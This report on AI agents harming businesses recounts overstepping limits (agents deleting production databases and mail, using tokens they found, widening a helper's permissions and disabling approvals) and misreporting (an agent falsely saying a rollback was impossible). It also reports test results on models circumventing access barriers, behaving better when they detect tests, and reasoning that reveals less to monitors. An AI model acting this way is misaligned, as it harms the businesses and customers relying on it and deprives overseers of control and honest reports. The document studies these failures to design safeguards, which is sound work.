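Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Railway's Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, but concedes that the setup page didn't make the choice obvious. These limits don't restrict what a token can do within its scope, however. If PocketOS needed the token for its production domains, even a token limited to one environment could probably have deleted the production data.

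Some critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. According to Information Age, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." The difference is small in practice, because an agent that can read a file can use any password in it.

### How the data came back

When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Yet Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive got the data restored within 30 minutes.

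Both accounts can be true. The 30 minutes began when the chief executive and Crane got in touch, and Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. The delete command had made the customer's own backups look unavailable, but Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back.

So apparently no data was permanently lost, but the deletion still did harm. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. In the cost rule, L has to include the time a business can't operate, even if the action is eventually undone.

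Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs (Railway, *Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The delay would have protected PocketOS, which noticed the loss within minutes. A company that closes for the weekend could still miss the deadline, since a delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon.

The delay also applies only to deletion of the whole volume. In a thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery and was told that these were "two very different scenarios". An agent should therefore ask before emptying a database, even where someone could undo the deletion of the volume.

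### Four other deletions

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, he describes using Claude Code in February 2026 to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a list of what it has built. The list was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began building duplicates.

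Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He then gave it an archive from the old computer for comparison. He didn't notice that the agent had put the old list back in use, and that list included the whole course platform. The agent said it would use Terraform to remove everything because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought it meant the duplicates and let it continue. Terraform deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. AWS found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

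Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, but by itself that mistake only created duplicates. Grigorev blames himself for delegating the commands, and says the agent had advised him to keep the two systems separate. He combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. An approval prompt showing only the command would probably not have helped, because he had already seen the agent announce it. He needed a list of what the command would delete, with the production database at the top. He now reads each plan and runs the commands himself, and an automatic test restores a backup every night.

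In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using to try it out. According to Fortune, the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and Lemkin reported that a freeze on all changes was in force. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself. A person should check whether an action can be undone instead of relying on the agent's answer.

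In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that the agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. It had found one wrong page number but hadn't corrected it. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* confirms that Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions. Correcting page numbers doesn't require deleting files, so a standing rule that blocked deletions would not have interfered with the task.

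Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X in February 2026 that an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email although she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. She believes the software dropped her instruction when it shortened a long conversation to fit the model's limits. That explanation is hers alone, but it is a good reason to set "never delete" in the mail program or the harness, where shortening the conversation can't erase it.

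### What the counts show

Cyera, which sells AI security software, has collected many more cases. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* describes how the company reviewed more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verified 344 that mattered to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system harmed an organization without any outside attacker. The reports came from sources such as news stories and programmers' forums, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents cause harm. Nobody knows how many agents were in use or how many accidents went unreported. Programmers also tend to write publicly about their accidents, which a payroll department probably wouldn't do.

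RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report that cites Cyera at third hand, attributes 65 cases of actual damage to deleted data. It also gives Cyera's estimate that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 cases. The estimate seems optimistic because it assumes that the person would have said no, and Grigorev didn't, even though he was watching.

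### Sending material to the wrong place

The owner of a deleted database usually notices quickly, but someone whose agent sends a file to the wrong person may never find out, and a company that does find out has little reason to publicize it. This may be why few public reports describe an office agent emailing the wrong client. Published disclosures also often lack detail. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) covers a security company's list of 59 incidents of various kinds, in which only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

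An agent should ask a person before uploading company material to any service the company hasn't approved, because it may use a hosting site merely as a convenient place to put a file while it works. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had posted 53 images from users to public hosting sites without OpenAI's knowledge, according to AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* (2026). OpenAI can't tell whose images they were because it can't link them to the accounts that uploaded them. A log of each upload and its source would at least let a company warn the people affected.

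Agents can also cause a leak through bad advice. If an engineer follows an agent's wrong suggestion and opens a private database to all staff, approval prompts on the agent's own actions would not catch the mistake. The engineer's change needs the same review as any other change to who can see data.

Surveys suggest that such exposure is common, though security companies paid for or helped run most of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports that 65% of organizations in one survey had at least one incident involving agents within a year, and 61% of those incidents exposed data. The survey doesn't distinguish a misdirected email from a stolen password. In a survey by the password-manager company 1Password, about four in ten organizations had agents that reached data they weren't approved to access. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents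 can reach data no one approved* (2026) quotes a respondent whose agent pulled figures from the wrong system and produced inaccurate reports. Even an agent that only reads data can therefore do harm if someone relies on its output.

A rule about unapproved services should cover employees as well as their agents, because people also leak a lot of data themselves. In a survey of 600 security chiefs, described in Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026), careless staff and other trusted users accounted for 43% of insider incidents on average, and AI or other autonomous systems for 28%. The survey didn't measure how much work each group did, so these figures don't show that agents are more careful. AI Central cites a separate finding that 34% of office workers have put customer data into public AI tools.

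### Email and shared files

Before an agent sends anything confidential, someone should check the recipient and open the attachment. Gmail lets a sender cancel a message for up to 30 seconds, but the security chiefs estimated that their companies take about seven hours to detect an insider incident, so in most cases it will be too late to cancel.

The attachment matters because a file can contain more than the sender sees. In February 2022, a British defence official emailed out a spreadsheet with details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had asked to move to Britain, apparently believing it held about 150 entries. No AI was involved, but an agent could easily make the same mistake with hidden rows or an old conversation quoted below a reply. An approval request could show the number of rows, any hidden sheets and every address in the copy line. Article 33 of the EU's data protection regulation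 generally gives a company 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

For harmless content, a company can use the number of recipients to decide when the agent should ask. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of an agent's announcements contain a mistake, a reviewer catches 70% of those, and each outside recipient of a mistaken announcement costs the company $5 in explanations and goodwill. Review then saves an average of 7 cents per recipient (2% × 70% × $5), so a $3 review is worthwhile above about 43 recipients, and the company might set the limit at 40. With a confidential attachment, the loss per recipient could be hundreds of times larger, so the agent should ask even for one recipient.

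As with other batches, the recipient limit has to apply to the whole job, so 400 separate emails count the same as one email to 400 people. A message to "all-staff" shows one address but may count as 900 recipients.

Before sharing a file, an agent should similarly count everyone who would gain access. It can add one colleague to a document the rest of the team already uses and report the change afterward. It should ask before creating a link that works for anyone or moving a file into a folder that more people can open. Withdrawing the link later stops new readers, and the program's access log may show whether anyone opened the file before then.

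### Payments and changed bank details

Accountants have long relied on separation of duties, which means that the person who prepares a payment may not release it. An employee then needs an accomplice to commit fraud, and a second person can catch mistakes before the money is sent.

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to prepare a payment to a supplier, looks it over and releases it. The agent doesn't count as a second party, because it followed the bookkeeper's instructions and used the bookkeeper's login. For this purpose the bookkeeper prepared the payment, so a colleague should release it.

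A second agent that checks the first one's work doesn't solve this if the same employee can instruct both. Both agents can also accept the same forged invoice, particularly if they run on the same model. The second agent may still help spot a duplicate or a misplaced decimal point, as long as a person releases the payment.

Having one login prepare payments and another release them gives no protection if the agent can reach both. The agent could prepare a payment as the bookkeeper and release it as the manager, and the log would show two people acting. PocketOS's agent used a token it found in a file, so the manager's login has to be kept where the agent can't find it. For the same reason, "person only" suits payments better than "ask first", which would give the agent the power to release payments so that it could carry out the approved ones.

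In a firm with one owner and no finance staff, only the owner can release the payment. The owner should at least compare it with the original invoice, because the agent's summary would repeat any error the agent had made.

Small regular bills can be an exception. If 1% of payments are wrong, a reviewer catches half the errors and each review costs $5, the cost rule sets the limit for paying without review at $1,000, assuming the company would lose the whole payment. The limit rises to $5,000 if the company would normally get 80% back, as when it pays a regular supplier twice by mistake. It falls to $200 for a new recipient, where one payment in twenty might be wrong or fraudulent. The finance manager could let the agent pay known suppliers under such a limit and report each payment, but should also cap the daily total so that the agent can't pay a $9,000 bill in ten parts of $900 without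 asking anyone.

The cap doesn't protect against changed bank details, because the supplier's name and the usual amount stay the same. If a fraudster sent the new details, the company may keep paying the fraudster until the real supplier complains. An agent can record the new details as pending. As with a lawyer's trust account, a person should phone the supplier on a number already on file before activating the details, and a different person should release the first payment.

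Restoring the old bank details doesn't recover money already sent. Under the rules of Nacha, which governs the ACH network used for ordinary US bank transfers, a sender can start reversing a duplicate or misdirected payment within five banking days, but the recipient may have emptied the account by then.

### Staff records, access rights and contracts

In staff records, an agent can correct an employee's phone number at the employee's request and report the change. It should treat an employee's new bank details like a supplier's, since fraudsters also try to redirect salaries. A change in pay should wait for the manager who has the authority to decide it. Back pay can fix an underpayment, but the employee may already have missed a rent payment, and an overpayment can be awkward to recover once the employee has spent it.

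A company can apply the usual limits by count to staff actions too, but some of these actions need a person even when they affect only one employee. An agent can collect attendance records for a disciplinary case, but a manager should decide whether to dismiss the employee and tell them the decision. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A manager who approves a dismissal without looking at the case would do little to satisfy that article.

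When someone leaves the company, removing their access promptly is usually safe, because an administrator can restore it if the leaving date was wrong. An agent can do this from the staff database and report it. But if the database shows that 30 people left on the same day, the agent should ask a person first, because a faulty update is the more likely explanation. Locking out a whole department does much more harm than 30 separate mistakes spread over a year.

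Giving access to a system discloses its contents, so the system's owner should approve the access and set an end date. In the 1Password survey, 40% of developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended. An agent should never widen its own access, even if it has an administrator's login and doing so would speed up the task; a person should make that change.

An AI agent can compare contract terms and flag renewal dates, but someone with authority to sign for the company should accept, renew or cancel the contract. A contract can bind a company even when no person saw it. Under the US E-SIGN Act, a contract isn't invalid solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party bound. The Act dates from 2000, when software was much simpler, but a company is still unlikely to escape a contract merely because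 an AI agent clicked "accept". A spending limit isn't enough by itself, since a free trial can turn into a three-year subscription or give the supplier rights over the company's data.

### Merging duplicate customer records

A company asks an agent to merge the duplicates among its 12,000 customer records. Each merge combines two records into one that holds all the orders and invoices from both. Many customer databases have no clean way to separate the records again.

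The agent finds 600 pairs of customer records that are likely duplicates. In 480 pairs, the email address and phone number both match. In 90, only the name and postal address match, and in 30, only the name matches. One of the 90 pairs belongs to Thomas Reed and his son, also named Thomas Reed, who live in the same house. If the agent merges their records, the son can see his father's invoices, and the father's next refund may go to the son's bank account.

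Before changing anything, the agent saves a copy of all 1,200 records, including which orders belong to which customer. The company also has nightly backups of the whole database, but restoring one to separate the Reeds would erase everyone's work since that night. The backups may also expire before anyone notices a wrong merge, which might not happen until an annual renewal. Railway's *Backups*, for example, lists a schedule that keeps daily copies for 6 days and monthly ones for 89 days.

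The agent then lists the pairs, sorted by how well they match. For each pair, it shows the fields that differ and the values it would keep. It makes more sense for a sales manager to start with the weak matches than to review a random sample. Suppose 12 pairs are really different customers, with one among the 480, three among the 90 and eight among the 30. Reading the 120 weaker pairs at 30 seconds each takes an hour and covers 11 of the 12. A random sample of 120 would include two or three.

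The manager removes the Reeds and ten other pairs, then notices that in 40 of the remaining pairs, one record shows that the customer has opted out of marketing and the other doesn't. The agent had planned to keep the newer value, which would have put some of these customers back on the mailing list. The manager changes the rule so that the agent always keeps an opt-out.

The manager also has the agent switch off automatic emails, so nobody gets a "welcome" message because their record changed. The manager then approves this exact list, and the agent merges 20 pairs and stops. Someone checks that the orders moved correctly before the agent merges the rest. One wrong pair remains, and if the customer complains, the company can use the saved copy to separate it by hand.

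For later duplicates, the company could let the agent merge and report up to ten pairs a day where both email and phone match and no other field conflicts. Larger batches and weaker matches would still need approval.

### Outcomes for company work

The limits on size and number are for each company to set. "Owner" means the person responsible for the system or the information.

| Action | Harm if it goes wrong | Means of undoing it | Who decides | Outcome |
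|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft or sort email, edit a document that keeps earlier versions | Wasted time | Earlier version, or move messages back | Employee, by standing rule | Proceed |
| Send a few routine messages to known recipients | Confusion | Send a correction | Employee, by standing rule | Proceed and report |
| Send a mass email, or any confidential file to a new recipient | A leak or public embarrassment | None once people have read it | Owner | Ask first |
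| Share a file outside its present group | A leak | Withdraw access, though people may have read it | Owner | Ask first |
| Upload company data to an unapproved service | A leak to the service or the public | Deletion by the service, if it agrees | Owner, with the security team | Ask first |
| Correct a few customer records | Wrong contact details | A log of the old values | Owner, by standing rule | Proceed and report |
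| Merge or change many customer records | Mixed-up accounts, disclosure | A saved copy, with some work | Owner | Ask first |
| Permanently delete a database or its contents | Lost records, days without service | Backup, if it works | Owner | Ask first |
| Pay a known supplier within set limits | A small loss | Refund | Finance manager, by standing rule | Proceed and report |
| Release any other payment | Lost or stolen money | Reversal by the bank, if it succeeds | Someone who didn't prepare it | Person only |
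| Activate changed bank details | Payments to a fraudster | Restoring the details stops only later payments | Finance employee who phoned the payee | Person only |
| Change someone's pay | Hardship, or an overpayment | Back pay or repayment | Manager | Ask first |
| Dismiss an employee | Lost livelihood, a legal claim | Reinstatement, if the employee agrees | Manager | Person only |
| Remove one leaver's access | An employee locked out | Restore access | Owner, by standing rule | Proceed and report |
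| Give someone access | Exposed data | Withdraw access, though people may have read it | Owner | Ask first |
| Widen the agent's own access | Larger mistakes later | Withdraw access and change the passwords | Owner | Person only |
| Accept, renew or cancel a contract | Unwanted obligations or a lost service | Usually the other party's consent | Authorized signatory | Person only |

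## Do agents stop and ask when they should?

An "ask first" rule protects a client or a recording only if the agent stops. Sometimes the software forces it to stop, but often the only safeguard is the model's trained tendency to ask. This tendency became much stronger during 2026. In tests, GPT-6 Astra keeps to almost every stated limit, but it much more often breaks limits it has to infer. Few of these tests resemble work in a studio or a law office.

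### How a model learns to ask

A confirmation policy lists the actions that an agent must check with its user first, such as making a purchase. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, OpenAI writes rules for high-risk actions, and developers who build products on the model can add their own. OpenAI trains the model to follow whatever rules it is given as text, so the company can correct a bad rule quickly without retraining the model.

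When instructions conflict, OpenAI's rules rank above the developer's, and the developer's rank above the user's. Suppose OpenAI's rules require an agent to ask before any purchase, and the developer also requires it to ask before changing a customer's record. If a bookkeeper types "stop asking me things", the agent should still ask in both cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of dots, the company's always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra. In some scenarios, testers instructed a dot never to ask permission. Early tests found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI then revised the policy, which reduced the problems in the scenarios that the testers tried.

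Much of the training works by trial and error. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and OpenAI penalizes unauthorized actions. This makes the model less likely to act without authorization, but it can still do so in situations unlike those in training.

### GPT-5.5 in April 2026

OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 and earlier models from 0 to 1 on confirmations and on avoiding damage:

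| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms financial transactions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confirms high-stakes communication | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Confirms in general | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Avoids accidental destruction | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Preserves the user's work in long tasks | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Reverts its own changes perfectly in long tasks | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.52 |

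The first three rows measure how well the model follows its confirmation policy while operating a computer. If 0.94 is the share of cases in which it asked when it should have, an agent that reaches 1,000 actions needing confirmation would take about 60 of them without asking. A score of 1.00 could still include a few failures, since 0.995 rounds up to 1.00 and would mean five unapproved payments in 1,000.

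The 0.90 measures whether the model keeps a user's changes and avoids accidental damage. The 0.57 comes from a harder situation, in which the agent has worked for a long time in a project that a simulated user was also changing, and then has to undo its own changes while leaving the user's alone.

This happens often in shared projects. A producer and an agent might work on the same song until the producer says, "take out what you added". If the agent has lost track of who recorded the new bass part, it may delete the producer's performance. An agent that scores well on avoiding destruction can still make this mistake. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on that test but 0.08 on the harder test of whether the user's work survives. OpenAI chose difficult cases for the harder test, so 0.57 probably understates how often an ordinary user's work survives, but it is still a good reason to save a copy before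 the agent starts.

### Sol and Astra in workplace software

OpenAI later tested GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in realistic applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI names no audio, video or legal software. The tests involved ambiguous instructions, complex permissions and some items that were easy to confuse, as two customers with nearly the same name would be, but every task could be completed safely.

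OpenAI ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default. The table shows how often each unwanted outcome occurred.

| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
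| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Disrupted service | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restriction | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy reduced unauthorized transactions by Sol by about four-fifths but data leaks by only about a third, and it made no clear difference to Astra's leaks. A purchase usually ends with an obvious step, such as a "Pay" button, that the model can match to a rule, whereas a leak can happen in an ordinary email, where the agent will ask only if it recognizes that the attachment is confidential. A company that relies on the model to ask should therefore worry more about leaks than about purchases.

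Deletion, a common cause of harm in the public reports from companies, hardly appears in these results. That is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each percentage is based on, so the 0.0% may come from a fairly small sample.

In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI reports a larger improvement, from 22.0% for Sol to 2.4% for Astra. These figures come from an internal benchmark of computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour, not from the card's workplace table. OpenAI ran the benchmark in a simpler setup without a confirmation policy so that it could include other companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5%, Claude Opus 5 11.5% and Claude Fable 5 18.3%. The benchmark table has no result for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, and it acknowledges that safeguards and computer tools still differed between providers.

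The same announcement gives results with Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands before they run and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Auto-review lowered Sol's rate from 22.0% to 4.3%, but Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%, probably because Astra no longer makes most of the mistakes that a second model can easily detect.

OpenAI also tested Auto-review directly for dots. OpenAI edited records of real tasks so that an action was no longer authorized, for instance by removing the sentence in which the user had allowed it. The test had 30 cases in each of six categories, including data disclosure, destructive actions and financial commitments. Auto-review generally caught these actions, but did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorized them.

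### Stated limits and implied limits

OpenAI attributes much of its models' overreach in coding to eagerness to finish and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. The habit is clearest in GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs when it met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have stopped the agent. But if a folder is closed to an agent because it holds another client's files, a one-in-five chance that the agent looks for another way in is too high.

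The models did much better after Auto-review had refused an action. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. Auto-review's message states that the action was unsafe and that the agent shouldn't attempt anything similar, whereas a plain error message doesn't indicate whether the agent should stop. This may explain the improvement, although the tests differ in other ways too. A company that writes its own error messages could add "do not try another route, ask the system's owner".

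The clearest evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs.

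The institute also found that Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages, in some cases even after recognizing them as automated. An agent that emails a partner for approval and gets an out-of-office reply should keep waiting for the partner's answer.

Agents have to infer more about their limits during long-running work. In one test, OpenAI changed a dot's permissions or the scope of its task partway through. The dot handled all 17 explicit permission changes correctly. OpenAI flagged 4 of the other 32 cases, where the boundaries were somewhat ambiguous. In another test, the dot did a series of related tasks, and the limits often changed between tasks without anyone telling it. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with twelve.

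OpenAI rates these violations as moderate, and one of its examples is carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. In a law office, that could be a serious breach of confidentiality if the tasks concern different clients. Starting a new session for each client, with access to only that client's files, would probably prevent most such breaches.

Serious overreach was rare in ordinary coding work. OpenAI simulated how Astra and Sol would each have continued 54,218 past tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

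In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, much as PocketOS's agent had used a token it found. In another case, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour to fix failing tests and merge the results. Astra gave the helper every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions. Because this removed confirmations from all the helper's later work, changing an approval setting should itself require a person's authorization.

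### Tests from outside OpenAI

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether an agent notices hazards that its instructions don't mention. It started with 40 tasks from OSWorld, the older computer-use test, that an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete. It kept the instructions but changed the surroundings, producing 45 tasks with a tempting shortcut and a safe route. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contains history from other sites. Deleting everything is the quicker way to do this, but it also destroys records the user never mentioned.

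The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished 28 of the 45 tasks safely. In the other 17 (37.8%), it reached the goal but caused damage on the way, and it did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an old model, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents. But a test that checks only whether an agent finished the job can count harmful runs like these as successes.

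Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then added a guardrail, a second model that checked each action before the agent took it. They chose Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had correctly classified 79.9% of 324 sample actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. With the guardrail, unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it.

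The guardrail probably helped so little because it had the same problem as the agent. To identify "delete all" as wrong, both have to detect the other sites in the history. The four guardrails in the study correctly classified only 43% to 57% of sample actions from the modified tasks. OpenAI's larger gains with Auto-review came from different tasks and newer models, so the two results don't contradict each other.

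*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes summarizing Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a destructive-action rate of 18–25% in Anthropic's own tests, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. Anthropic supplied the beginning of the model's output in these tests, so the rates don't describe normal use. According to the same notes, Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs. These figures are second-hand, but they show how much a failure rate depends on the test setup.

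Researchers have also begun to test directly whether agents hold back when they should. Benchmarks include *AgentAbstain* (July 2026), *SteerBench-Work* (August 2026) and *DelegationBench* (October 2026).

### How much the scores can tell a buyer

Most of these numbers come from OpenAI, which sells the model. To its credit, OpenAI built the tests of refusals and warnings after Astra's training had ended, so the model couldn't have been trained on them. But a good result on a developer's own test may not carry over to someone else's. With the same underlying model, the guardrail DeAction scored 84% on the benchmark its developers published with it but 58% on OSGuard.

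Models also sometimes recognize that they are in a test, and may behave better because of it. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of this in Astra's written reasoning 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such signs in 41% to 51% of Astra's runs in its own tests, depending on the setting. It concluded that a low rate of misbehaviour in those tests was not strong evidence either way.

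Some of the drop in flags could also come from overreach that the monitor missed. The monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and in OpenAI's other tests, Astra's reasoning was shorter and revealed less than Sol's. The workplace results seem less affected by this problem because they count outcomes, such as a payment or a leaked file.

Whether a person should review an agent's action can depend more on the choice of test than on the choice of model. For the client email in the cost rule, a mistake costs $1,500, a review costs $3, and a reviewer catches half the mistakes, so review is worthwhile if more than 4 emails in 1,000 are wrong. In the workplace tests, Astra with its confirmation policy sent unauthorized communications at a rate of 14 in 1,000, so a person should review the email. The rate of serious flags in the simulated coding work was about 0.6 in 1,000, and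 by that figure the email would go out unreviewed.

Neither rate applies well to the email. OpenAI made the workplace tests unusually tricky, and the coding tasks are weak evidence of how an agent writes to clients. Neither test counts mistakes in authorized emails, such as quoting the wrong price. A company would need to review about 750 of its own agent's emails without finding a mistake before it could be reasonably confident that the mistake rate is below 4 in 1,000. It would also have to start again after changing models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra.

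### Asking too often

The workplace tests measure harm, so an agent that asked for confirmation before every click could get a perfect score of 0% and still be useless. Confirmation scores have the same weakness unless the test also includes actions the agent should take without asking.

Astra doesn't seem to have become safer simply by doing less. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of business workflows, compared with 18.1% for Sol. But an agent can also appear more cautious because it does less. When OpenAI gave Astra up to a simulated year for each task, Astra worked around warnings slightly less often, and the company suggests this may be because Astra engaged less with the tasks.

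Needless questions add up quickly because most actions don't require a question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 1,000 actions and should ask about 20 of them. It asks about 19 of those 20 and about 10% of the other 980. The user gets 117 questions, and 98 of them, or about five in six, are needless. Reducing the 10% to 1% would leave about 29 questions, most of them worth reading.

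A question also causes less delay if the agent keeps working while it waits for the answer. In Codex, Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent preparing a court document could ask the lawyer which of two exhibits to use and check the citations in the meantime, so the question would take a few seconds of the lawyer's time and cause almost no delay.

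OpenAI acknowledges that its automated checks also sometimes pause legitimate work. When OpenAI tested Auto-review for dots, it measured how many bad actions the reviewer caught and how many of 5,000 ordinary requests from employees the reviewer refused.

A firm can run a small version of this test on a copy of its own software filled with invented data. A law office might write ten requests that should make the agent ask and ten that shouldn't. For example, the agent should ask before moving a deadline later, but not before adding a new one. If it asks about both, the office can narrow its confirmation policy. If it moves the deadline without asking, the office should set the case-management system to block that change until a person approves it.

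## Do people notice a wrong action when asked to approve it?

When a case-management system holds an agent's change to a deadline for approval, this protects the client from a wrong date only if the reviewer notices the error. In three experiments from 2026, reviewers let through between about a quarter and nearly nine-tenths of wrong actions. They did worst when one dangerous command appeared in a series of routine ones, and best when the request connected the action to the user's original instruction.

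### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of controlling an agent. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

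One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let eight necessary actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Yan assigned the actions to these categories beforehand, so errors in labelling tools by consequence couldn't affect the results.

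| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach stopped in total | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. In Yan's adjusted comparison, they stopped 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, though the second difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions. Writing the rules took about half a minute, so they didn't clearly save time.

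The rules protected people so little because participants mostly left the decision for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, the assistant requested approval for 199, and participants approved 133 of those. Another 15 went ahead under "allow" rules, and "never" rules stopped 31. Participants had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that the assistant carried out.

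Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the tasks. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule. Participants couldn't have known in advance that both actions would be overreach, and "never" rules in other categories blocked 11 necessary actions. A company often knows more about the job than these participants did, so it can choose "never" with more confidence.

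It is unclear why people approved more overreach after writing rules. Those who chose "never" didn't see the requests, so the remaining reviewers may have been more permissive. But that can't be the whole explanation, because more overreach went ahead among rule writers overall. Choosing "ask" may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but which does little harm. Excluding that call, the group approved 32% of overreach. A participant may also want the lounge pass. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. In 56 cases, participants in the standing-rules group were asked to approve a kind of action after answering "never" to a similar example before the task, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds when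 they saw the details, or they may have clicked without much thought.

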